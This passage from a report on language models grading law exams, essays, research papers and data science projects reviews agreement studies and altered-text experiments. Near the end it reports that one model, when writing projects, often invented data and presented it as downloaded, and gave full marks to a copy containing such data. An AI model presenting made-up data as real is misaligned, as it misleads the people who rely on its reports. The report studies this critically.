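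In one test, newer models also marked university work much lower than teaching assistants did. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares the two on 56 student projects, marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks correlated with the assistants' at 0.74 but were 41 points lower on average. GPT-6 Sol's correlated at 0.61 and were 48 points lower. The models had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may partly explain the low marks.

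Smaller models from the same companies showed no consistent pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were only 6 points too low on average but had the weakest correlation, 0.46, while GPT-6 Luna's had a correlation of 0.70 and were 41 points too low.

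## Law exams: long answers marked against a detailed standard

A law exam question typically describes an invented dispute and asks how the law applies to it. The examiner's rubric often lists the issues a good answer should raise and the points for each, which gives graders more specific things to check than the general criteria in the psychology study. A student who misunderstands a legal concept will usually apply it wrongly, so conceptual accuracy makes up a large part of the mark.

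### Four American final exams

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, marked a large Contracts exam and, months later, had ChatGPT mark the same answers. He gave the model little guidance, but its marks correlated very highly with his, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* He then joined five other law professors in a larger study.

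In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mark 205 final exam submissions in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations that professors at leading American law schools had already marked. With the professor's detailed rubric in the prompt, correlations between GPT-5's marks and the professor's ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. Without guidance, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

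An exam answer has the same length and vocabulary whether or not the prompt includes a rubric, so a grader that responded only to such features would not have improved when given a list of legal points. Correlation ignores overall severity, so the rubric must have changed how GPT-5 ranked the students, not just made it stricter. Part of the gain may come from learning the professor's preferences, such as how many points each issue earns. Posner says that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the model reproduces one professor's approach.

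The result without guidance is harder to interpret. Nagl cites research showing that law marks rise with the length of the answer and the amount of legal jargon. On American school essays, length alone predicted the markers' scores about as well as GPT-5 did on the law exams without a rubric. A longer law answer can also cover more legal issues, so length and knowledge are hard to separate in law too.

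Asking GPT-5 to score each rubric element separately did not improve agreement further. One professor marked a question twice, and the two sets of marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers reviewed the largest discrepancies and found mistakes by both the professor and the model, so some of the professor's mistakes lower GPT-5's correlations.

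The researchers conclude that such models can "roughly approximate" a law professor's grading. They recommend using them to check professors' marks and to give students feedback on practice exams and midterms. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the six, told Artificial Lawyer (*AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors*, 2025) that nobody yet knows whether models are as reliable as human markers. He also noted that professors had written both the exams and the rubrics.

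In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Schwarcz advises professors to mark first and then look for discrepancies with a model. Jack Graves of Syracuse University has the model mark first, using a rubric, model answers and samples he has already marked, and then spot-checks the results. The order matters for research as well as fairness, because second markers drift towards a mark they have already seen. Agreement between Graves and the model would therefore be weaker evidence that the model marks well than agreement between two independent marks.

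### German case solutions

Al Zubaer and colleagues tested how much each part of the prompt contributes. German law students write an opinion that works through a case step by step, and markers score it from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. In the public-law case, a city bans pigeon feeding although the ban was not on the council's agenda, and a resident challenges an order to stop. In the criminal-law case, a woman alters a vehicle inspection sticker, obstructs a driver who then crashes, and persuades her sister to take the blame for a speeding offence. Students also had to decide whether a court could use drugs police found in the sister's flat as evidence.

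All 27 models marked every script three times with each of four prompts. The table gives the average QWK for two of the models.

| Prompt | GPT-5, criminal | GPT-5, public | GPT-5.1, criminal | GPT-5.1, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| With rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| With reference solution | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| With both | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

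GPT-5 had the highest agreement of any model in both subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved similarly, from 0.16 to 0.57 in criminal law and from 0.57 to 0.88 in public law. GPT-5.1 got worse, so a model may grade badly even with a good rubric, and an examiner would have to test each new version.

The criminal-law scripts come from the earlier study in which older models, without a rubric or reference solution, barely agreed with the markers (0.06 at best). The improvement since then isn't due to newer models alone. Given only the task, 23 of the 27 models still scored below 0.10. GPT-5 reached 0.31, and gained about as much again when given the rubric and reference solution.

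The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the reference solution did, even though the solution contains more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked a way to turn legal quality into points. The criminal-law result partly supports this. A legal expert wrote that rubric after the markers had finished, so GPT-5 can't have gained simply by applying the markers' own point scheme. But the expert worked from the instructor's written guidance, which may also have shaped the markers' decisions.

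In public law, GPT-5's QWK of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used the same rubric. But GPT-5 gave exactly the instructor's mark to only 29% of the scripts and came within one point on 67%. The public-law marks ranged from 1 to 15, and such a wide spread raises QWK. In criminal law, GPT-5 came within one point on 42% of the scripts.

The public-law figure also comes from only 16 scripts, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. If QWK varies from sample to sample about as much as a correlation does, the 95% interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.97 for public law and 0.43 to 0.73 for criminal law. The public-law figure of 0.91 is also the highest from 108 combinations of model and prompt, so it is probably partly due to luck.

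The criminal law answers were more than four times as long as the others, but the two sets of scripts differ in almost every other way. The lower agreement in criminal law therefore can't be confidently attributed to length.

| | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 16 | 71 |
| Average length | 1,481 words | 6,573 words |
| Conditions | Five hours, law books only | Take-home, several months, any source |
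| Marker | The instructor who set the exam | Research assistants |
| Author of the rubric | The same instructor | A legal expert, afterwards |

Students with months to research a harder case can also argue it in more ways. There is no figure for how well two markers agree on the criminal-law scripts, so 0.60 could be far below the human level or close to it. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to set the same case with two word limits and keep the rubric and markers the same.

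Combining models raised agreement here, unlike in the psychology study. For example, when Al Zubaer and colleagues took the lowest mark from three smaller open models, QWK in criminal law was 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the best of the three alone. Taking the lowest mark makes lenient grading stricter, which raises QWK even if no model judges the law any better. The researchers' breakdown of errors supports this explanation, since the combinations mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

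### Who pays for the chicken?

Agreement figures don't show what a grader gave credit for. That requires looking at individual answers and the reasons for their marks, as Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) did for a mock Thai bar exam in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three trained bar examiners, known as A, B and C, and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers. All of them had the question, the official marking regulation and a reference solution.

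In one exam question, three friends form a partnership to sell grilled chicken. One of them orders 100,000 baht of fresh chicken over the objections of the other two, who refuse to accept it when it arrives. Students must decide who has to pay the supplier.

Under Thai law, a partner may not make a contract that another partner has objected to, but this rule applies only among the partners. Anything a partner does in the ordinary course of the business binds all the partners in their dealings with outsiders. Buying chicken is ordinary business for a chicken seller, so each of the three owes the supplier the full amount despite the objection. A student who confuses the two rules has missed the concept that the question tests.

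The regulation ties the mark to two judgements, whether the conclusion matches the reference solution and how good the reasoning is.

| Reasoning | Conclusion matches | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no category |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no category |

One answer, labelled C4, received these marks.

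| Marker or grader | Mark | Stated reason, or the researchers' reading of it |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 0 | Ignores partnership liability and cites provisions that don't apply |
| Examiner B | 4 | Partly sees the external rule, doesn't distinguish the internal one, wrong about who must pay |
| Examiner C | 3 | Wrong conclusion, good reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | Doesn't work through the distinction, but the conclusion is close enough |
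| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | Doesn't discuss the internal rule, but the conclusion matches |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Uses the right framework and the conclusion matches |

Examiner B and Claude both gave 4, but B judged the student's conclusion wrong and Claude judged it right. A study that compared only the marks would count this as perfect agreement.

Claude and Gemini both flagged the missing distinction but still gave full credit for the conclusion. Without the distinction, a student has no sound way to reason from the partners' objection to a debt that all three owe. B's comment suggests that the student did not reach that conclusion at all, though the published comments alone are not enough to confirm this.

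Knowing the law did not prevent this. Eight of the models had earlier taken the same exam alongside 42 students and legal practitioners, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. Gemini scored 9 out of 10 on the chicken question, so it could evidently apply the distinction itself, yet it accepted C4's conclusion. GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave C4 the highest mark, scored only 2 on that question.

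GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, is a clearer example of giving credit for a bare conclusion. In another question, a company replaces its directors, and two of the old ones then buy refrigerators in its name and keep them. The company must pay, because a specific section of the Civil and Commercial Code protects sellers who deal in good faith. Three of the answers reached that conclusion without naming the section. In its comments, Mini consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it gave 7.5 to 8, the marks for good reasoning, because the conclusion was correct.

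Mini seems to agree with B and C, who gave these three answers 6 to 8, although B commented that the good-faith rule was implicit in the reasoning of one of them. Across all 15 answers, Mini's marks correlated with B's at −0.21. A psychology grader would make the same mistake if it gave full marks to a student who correctly predicts that a seatbelt alarm makes drivers buckle up but explains this as punishment.

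Claude made a different mistake on one of these answers. It gave a 7 and wrote that the candidate had relied on the good-faith section, but the researchers say the answer never names that section. Gemini noted that the section was missing and gave 5.5. Claude seems to have supplied the missing law itself, as Mixtral did when it credited pupils with ideas about particles that they had not written down.

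Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, treating the missing section as fatal. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range that B and C used, and none consistently marked as A did. A law school that shared A's view would therefore have to write it into the rubric, because switching models would probably not be enough.

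The models also depended on the reference solution. Agreement among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the reference solution. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 answers on one area of law.

### A different answer, and an error with consequences

A law grader must also give credit for a defensible solution that differs from the examiner's and avoid penalising the same error twice. Both requirements test whether the grader understands the law.

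German law regulates how examiners treat defensible answers and follow-on errors in state exams. These exams control entry to the legal profession, so the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation applies to them. According to Nagl, an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the student has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, and courts can fully review this. A defensible answer with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than a strong one. When an earlier mistake leads to a follow-on error, the examiner may decide how heavily the follow-on error weighs but may not count the original mistake again.

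The pigeon case can show why these rules are hard to apply. Suppose that the reference solution says the ban is valid and the order against the resident is lawful, but that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the missing agenda item makes the ban void. Three students depart from the reference solution:

- Anna argues, with good reasons, that the missing agenda item makes the ban void. The order has no legal basis, so she never reaches the question of whether the city applied the ban correctly.
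- Ben says that the ban is void because a city may never regulate what people feed to animals, which is simply wrong. He then concludes, consistently, that the order has no legal basis.
- Clara makes Ben's mistake but goes on to uphold the order, which contradicts her own finding that the ban is void.

A marker who followed the German rules could give Anna a high mark. Ben would lose marks for his mistake about the city's powers, but not again for what follows from it. Clara would lose marks for the same mistake and for the contradiction.

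A grader that compared only the conclusions with the reference solution would rank the students almost in reverse order. Anna and Ben would score the same, because both conclude that the ban is void and the order unlawful. Clara would score higher, because one of her conclusions matches the reference solution.

To rank the three correctly, the grader has to know enough law to recognise that Anna's view is defensible and Ben's is not. It also has to judge each later step against what the student decided earlier. Grading psychology essays requires similar judgement, for instance when a student defends a theory that the marker rejects, or builds a classroom programme on a wrong definition.

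A rubric can do some of this work in advance. Nagl suggests that it give credit for the argument when a dispute affects only the result, and set out a separate path when another defensible decision adds or removes steps. If an answer takes an unforeseen path, the grader should pass it to the examiner. If an answer contradicts itself, as Clara's does, the grader must not simply pick the version that scores best.

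Nagl searched the literature up to October 2026 and found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on either defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. The nearest evidence comes from BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to develop. Its grader compares each solution with a reference solution and scores it on ten general criteria. The grader's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average mark given by three markers. It disagreed with the markers most on presentation and on results that students had reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. The second kind of disagreement is what one would expect from a grader that relied too heavily on the reference.

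In the Thai study, examiners disagreed about how to value the same incomplete reasoning. None of the contested answers reached a different result by a different line of reasoning, so the study doesn't fill the gap.

Detailed rubrics produced the highest correlations with the professor's marks in the American study, but Posner warns that they constrain a marker's judgement when students give creative or unexpected answers. If a class has few such answers, a grader could mark all of them wrongly and still give marks that correlate well with the professor's.

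### Judging the law or matching the points

When a rubric improves a grader's marks, the grader may be using the rubric to decide what matters and then judging whether the student got the law right, or it may be adding up marks for passages that resemble the listed points. Both methods probably give similar marks on ordinary scripts, as with keywords in short answers.

One study that Nagl describes suggests how badly point-matching can go wrong. In Poland, a committee marks exams for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. Researchers gave a language model the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark three judgments written by AI. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

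Three texts is a very small sample, and AI-written judgments may look more complete than students' work. Still, this grader had everything that the German results suggest a grader needs. A rubric usually lists what a good answer contains, but an answer can contain most of it and also a mistake that makes the whole judgment unacceptable. Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors beforehand, but nobody has tested whether this would have caught the ones in Poland.

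Some evidence suggests that models do more than match points on a list. GPT-5 had no list when it marked the German public-law scripts with only the task (agreement of 0.58) or the American exams without guidance (up to 0.80), so it must have relied on its knowledge of law, the quality of the writing, or both. Adding a rubric raised agreement in both studies. We would expect this if the model understood the law but not the examiner's priorities. We would also expect it if the model responded to good writing and then matched points as well.

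More ordinary scripts wouldn't settle the matter. Nagl proposes taking a real answer, changing one thing, and deciding beforehand how far the mark may move. The table applies this method to law. The first, second, fourth and fifth changes follow Nagl's proposals, and the third comes from Nagl's warning that students sometimes state a rule in order to reject it.

| Change to a real answer | If the grader judges the law | If the grader matches points |
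|---|---|---|
| Replace the expected solution with an equally good defensible one | Mark stays about the same | Mark falls |
| Delete the reason that decides an issue, but keep the conclusion | Mark falls | Mark falls only if the rubric lists the reason |
| Have the student state the correct rule and then wrongly reject it | Mark falls | Mark stays the same |
| Make an early decision wrong and later steps consistent with it | Mark falls for the one error | Mark falls again at each later step |
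| Add a court decision that doesn't exist | Mark doesn't rise | Mark may rise |

The third change is especially informative because it leaves the correct rule in the script word for word, so an automatic check of the grader's quotations would find nothing wrong.

Another useful test would be to alter the rubric, as Yeadon and colleagues altered the solutions to physics questions. Researchers could give the same grader two rubrics for the pigeon case, one treating the ban as valid and the other as void. Anna's mark should hardly change, because her argument is defensible under either. If it rose steeply when the rubric matched her conclusion, the grader would be rewarding agreement with the examiner.

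Markers would also have to score the altered scripts, without knowing what had changed. Researchers can't decide for themselves whether an alternative solution is defensible or a missing reason is decisive, since the three Thai examiners could not agree on how much one missing section mattered.

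## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts

The clumsy paragraph on negative reinforcement is easy to repair without touching its psychology:

> Negative reinforcement is when something bad stops because you did something, so you do that thing more. For example, a car keeps beeping until you put your seatbelt on, and then it stops, so next time you put it on. It is not the same as punishment, which makes you do the thing less.

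This version makes the same claims and gives the same example as the student's, so any extra points it gets from a psychology grader are for the English. In an altered-text experiment, researchers rewrite many answers this way, changing only the language. They have the grader score both versions of each answer and average the differences. Students who know more also tend to write better, but this doesn't bias the result because researchers compare each answer only with its own rewrite.

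An unchanged score is a good sign only if the grader also responds to content, because a grader that gave every answer a 7 would pass this test.

### When language is part of the mark

In a test of English, correcting an essay's grammar should raise its score. *Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024), an early experiment, tested this on essays by English learners, including 1,100 from the TOEFL, a test for people who want to study in English. GPT-4 Turbo corrected all the errors in each essay, then made the corrected text more elaborate or simpler. A program misspelled words or shuffled the sentences. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had trained BERT, an older kind of neural network, on marked essays.

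| Change to the TOEFL essays | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| More elaborate language | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle all the sentences | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

The figures for elaborate and simple language make sense only as changes from the corrected essay, though the paper doesn't say so.

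All three graders responded to errors, as they should in a language test. BERT's scores agreed with the human marks far better than GPT-4 Turbo's did (QWK of 0.74 against 0.38), but they barely fell when the sentences were shuffled. Llama 3 70B lowered its scores by a fifth of a point for shuffled sentences and raised them by more than a point for elaborate wording. Few teachers would see a large improvement in one of the elaborate versions, which changed "wanna save up and work hard to get money" to "accumulate sufficient capital and diligently strive to generate income".

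These models are now far out of date. The researchers also did not vary the essays' content, because changing what an essay says always changes some of its words.

### Graders told to ignore language

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested graders that were told to ignore language. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essays on social issues. They then reworded each answer in three ways, making 180 new answers. One version had grammar and spelling errors, one was informal ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and one had phrasing typical of people writing in a second language.

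Two models scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt defined each score and instructed the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Rewording of the essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
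| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the average change was only about 0.1 points for each model. The only statistically reliable penalty outside the essays was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted from mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

The essay penalties were also very uniform. For Llama's scores on informal essays, Cohen's d (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 4.25. The standard deviation was therefore only about 0.45 points, so Llama must have taken about two points off nearly all 20 essays.

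Jadhav and colleagues call the two models state of the art, but both came out in the second half of 2024, more than a year before the study. Both are mid-sized, with roughly 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each.

The results probably differ between subjects because mathematics and programming answers have something definite to check. If the equation is 2x = 8, then x = 4 is right however the student words the answer. An essay on a social issue has no such result, so the grader has to judge how good the argument is, and its impression of the writing can affect that judgement. A psychology essay falls between the two, because its definition of negative reinforcement is either right or wrong but the quality of its discussion is a matter of judgement.

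The experiment has weaknesses that matter for the essays in particular. The researchers wrote the essays, reworded them and set the reference marks themselves. They don't report asking anyone else whether the versions made the same points, though an argument can lose precision when it is reworded as slang. All the original answers were good, with reference marks between 7 and 10, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Because no answer was wrong, the study can't show whether a fluent wrong answer would have scored higher than a clumsy right one.

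### A scoring system built to ignore language

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* tested a system that scores short answers about how to act in a described situation, and found it much less sensitive to wording. Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan, who wrote the paper, work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test.

In this system, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family look for particular features in the answer. If the question is about two friends clashing over a group project, one feature might be a suggestion for managing the disagreement. A formula fitted to human ratings, rather than the language model, then turns these features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them again.

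To imitate bad spelling, a program changed, deleted or inserted characters at random. With 30% of the characters altered, "our scoring system is robust to spelling errors" becomes "ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs". The average score was 3.11 for the original answers, 2.98 with 30% of the characters altered, 2.80 with 35% and 2.24 with 40%.

Walsh and Ivan call random errors a worst case because real misspellings follow patterns. That is true of legibility, but random errors may be a mild test of bias because they don't indicate who wrote the answer. A phrase like "it keep beeping untill you put the seatbelt on" suggests a writer with limited English, which a grader may associate with weak work. About 80% of the students described themselves as native or near-native speakers, and the experiment didn't include non-native phrasing.

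The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers for different reading levels, measured with a formula that uses word and sentence length to estimate the American school grade a reader needs. The originals averaged grade 10.5. The simplest versions, at about grade 3, scored 2.89, and the most complex, at about grade 13, scored 3.22. A difference of a third of a point across ten grades is small, but the scores rose almost steadily with the reading level. The simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words against 54 for the originals, so they may have lost some content. In one of the paper's examples, an answer scored 4.6 both before and after GPT-5 mini simplified it by nine grades.

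Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 (d = −0.24), whereas duplication raised scores in older scoring programs. Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised the average from 3.11 to 3.28.

The system did respond to content. The average score fell to 1.69 when the researchers paired answers with questions about a different skill, but only to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill. An answer about how one group should cooperate therefore still earned some credit as an answer about another group.

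The answers averaged only 54 words, though, and the results come from one system, which its makers tested themselves. Walsh and Ivan warn that systems using less capable models may not handle spelling errors as well.

### Research papers rewritten by a model

Conferences and reviewers have begun to use language models to review research papers, which are much longer than student essays and full of specialised content. In October 2026, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested how much a paper's wording affects such reviews in *Style over Substance?*. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four versions, which imitated native academic English, non-native academic English, a confident tone and a hesitant tone.

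The rewriting prompts required every version to keep the original's scientific content, length and structure, among other things, and to be in grammatical, professional English. The non-native versions used a narrower range of words, stock phrases and sentence patterns but contained no errors. Six models then reviewed every version and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

Whether a paper was in native or non-native English made almost no difference to its rating. For all six models, the average ratings of the two versions were within 0.1 of each other. GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for 17% of the papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and the two versions the same for the rest.

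The rewriting could have been too subtle for any reviewer to notice. To check, the researchers had the models review 126 of the papers again, with instructions to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for 27% of the papers and the non-native version higher for 4%, and three other models also clearly favoured the native version. Most of the models could therefore tell the two versions apart, but the difference hardly affected their ratings unless the prompt told them to weigh style.

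Tone mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hesitant one higher for 6%. For 21% of the papers, only the confident version scored above the researchers' acceptance threshold, and for 2.8%, only the hesitant version did. The other five models also favored the confident version more often than the hesitant one.

The researchers treat confidence as a matter of style, which is debatable. Their result is mostly a penalty for heavy hedging. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" and "likely", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, ratings from all three models tested fell. Adding words like "clearly" to the hesitant versions also lowered ratings.

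A hedge can also change what a sentence claims. A student who writes that negative reinforcement "may perhaps" make a behaviour more frequent makes a weaker claim than the textbook does, and a marker could reasonably wonder whether the student is sure of the definition. An automatic check of factual consistency scored the hesitant papers at 0.895 and the other versions at 0.96 or more. Removing the hedges and similar words from the hesitant papers raised their score to 0.935.

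### Every rewrite changes more than one thing

The peer-review experiment also shows why comparing an original with a single rewrite can mislead. The table gives the average ratings for the original papers and for the confident and hesitant versions.

| Reviewer model | Original | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
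| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Gemini rated the hesitant papers 0.77 lower than the originals and the confident papers 0.55 lower, so the hesitant tone accounts for only 0.22 of the drop. The rest must come from something the two versions share, perhaps that Claude Opus 5 rewrote both of them one section at a time, without seeing the other sections. Without the confident papers, the researchers might have blamed the whole drop on the hesitant tone.

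Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that whenever researchers edit a text to see how a model reacts, they change other wording along with the property they want to test, and the model may react to any of these changes. For example, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

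Yang and colleagues then re-examined a published claim that a patient's gender and writing style affect models' decisions about medical care. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase. The researchers point out that the other 115 don't rule out an effect, since the dataset was small and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning.

The remedy is to make a third version of each text, a neutral rewrite that alters the wording but not the property under study. The neutral rewrite should change about as much text as the targeted one. On one of the medical questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from altering 5% of the text to altering 60%. For an essay, the effect of informal language would then be

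$$\text{score of the neutral rewrite} - \text{score of the informal rewrite}$$

Jadhav and colleagues had no neutral rewrites in formal English, which would have shown how much of the penalty was for informality. Some of it may come from the rewording itself, though probably not most. If rewording only made the scores unstable, some would have risen and others fallen, at least where there was room to rise, but Llama took about two points off nearly every informal essay. The kind of rewording also clearly mattered. Llama took 1.3 points more off informal essays than off essays with grammar errors, and Qwen took 0.9 more, though the informal versions probably changed more of the text.

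It is hard to get a neutral rewrite of a student's essay from a model, because simply asking for a rewrite improves the essay. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 20,000 American school essays at six levels of writing quality, and also without any instruction about style. They scored the results with a statistical model fitted to human marks, not with a language model. The rewrites without a style instruction scored about as high as those at level 4 of 6, well above the originals.

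Rewriting can also add content. GPT-4o checked its own rewrites and rejected fewer than 4% at any level for altering the content. But in the paper's example, a student mentions the argument that teachers should design summer projects so that students will have "the ability to learn over the summer", and the top-level rewrite changes this to "a structured opportunity for summer learning". The word "structured" adds a reason for involving teachers that the student hadn't given.

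Rewriting professional prose can raise or lower its scores. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that when a language model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers, model reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. In the October 2026 experiment, Gemini's ratings fell even for the confident rewrites. Student essays usually contain errors for a rewriter to remove, while a research paper may have few. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline effect of rewriting with their own texts, rewriter and grader, and can't borrow it from another study.

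Formatting changes alone can affect a model's scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), four models scored altered versions of ten school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of the ten paraphrases. On average, the models did worst when the only changes were blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. Ten essays is a very small sample, and requiring an exact match is strict, since the models' scores were off by less than half a point on average.

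### Why the results differ

The two models that penalised informal essays date from 2024, and most of the graders that were little affected by language are newer. Progress in the models may therefore explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain all of it. Gemma 3 is smaller than either 2024 model and came out only a few months after Llama 3.3, yet it did not reliably favour either native or non-native papers. GPT-5-mini is newer, but it was more likely to score German schoolchildren's physics too low when their language was weak.

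The studies also used different kinds of rewriting. The non-native research papers contained no errors, and the misspelled answers about group work contained errors that no learner would make. Neither resembled the clumsy paragraph, with its missing verb endings and everyday words, but the essays that lost points did. The studies may therefore be consistent, because a model could tolerate typing errors and plain but correct English and still mark down slang and learners' grammar.

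The design of the scorer probably matters more than the instruction to ignore language. In the Acuity Insights system, the model checks whether an answer contains specific points, and it can recognize a suggestion to hold a group meeting even if the suggestion is misspelled. In the mathematics answers, the grader could similarly look for x = 4. For the essays, Jadhav and colleagues asked for a single score based on general descriptions of quality, which leaves more room for the writing to influence the result. No one has had the same model score the same reworded answers both by checking for specific points and by giving a single overall score, which would show how much the design contributes.

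The instruction not to penalise language may still have reduced the penalties, but the researchers never ran the prompt without it. The peer-review experiment shows only that prompts can increase a model's attention to style.

The effect of wording doesn't vary consistently with text length. Wording mattered little in 54-word answers and entire research papers, but it mattered in the 35-word physics explanations. These studies also differ in subject, model and type of rewriting, so they can't show how length alone changes the effect of wording.

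A 1,500-word psychology essay, marked against general criteria for argument and use of sources, is more like the essays that lost points than the short answers that didn't. A department could test its own grader on past essays by students who write in a second language. For each essay, one person would correct only the grammar and spelling, and another would make about as many neutral wording changes but leave the errors in place. If the corrected versions scored higher than the neutral ones, the difference would be the points the grader had taken off for language.

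## Experiments that change the facts and keep the wording

Researchers can also plant an error in an essay by making one statement false and leaving the rest of the prose unchanged. A grader that checks content should lower the mark, and lower it more for a wrong definition that the whole essay depends on than for a wrong date. A model may point out the planted error in its comments and still give the essay the same mark as the original, but most planted-error tests check only the comments.

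### Seven faults in one data science project

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, which compared models with teaching assistants, also tested how single faults affect the marks models give. Its author, Rohan Alexander, took a high-scoring project on earthquake data, made up of scripts and a short paper, that a language model had written. Alexander made seven copies with one fault in each. Seven models then marked all eight versions three times, using a 26-item rubric worth 108 points. The table gives their average marks as percentages.

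| Planted fault | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Haiku 4.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Model leaves out an adjustment the paper claims | 77 | 77 | 84 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong headline finding | 82 | 87 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
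| Tests that check nothing | 80 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| Wrong data source named | 83 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Causal claim resting on an association | 85 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Reference to a missing table | 84 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Only the invented data lowered the mark much, because the marking instructions listed invented data among four faults that bring a mark of 0 for the whole project. The graders had to find the fault and quote the evidence, but they didn't have to decide how serious it was. Nagl advises law examiners to define fatal errors in advance, and this worked here for six of the seven graders.

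The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave full marks to all eight versions. It tolerated invented data in its own work as well as in the planted copy. When Haiku wrote projects, it often made up the data and presented them as real. GPT-6 Sol gave its first submissions an average score of 0, Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 2, and Haiku gave them 54.

A marker in statistics or psychology would probably take the false causal claim seriously, since confusing an association with a cause is a conceptual error. The claim lowered scores by 2 points on average, but Opus 5.5 gave that copy 3 points more than the original. The wrong headline finding lowered scores by 3 points on average and did not change Opus's score.

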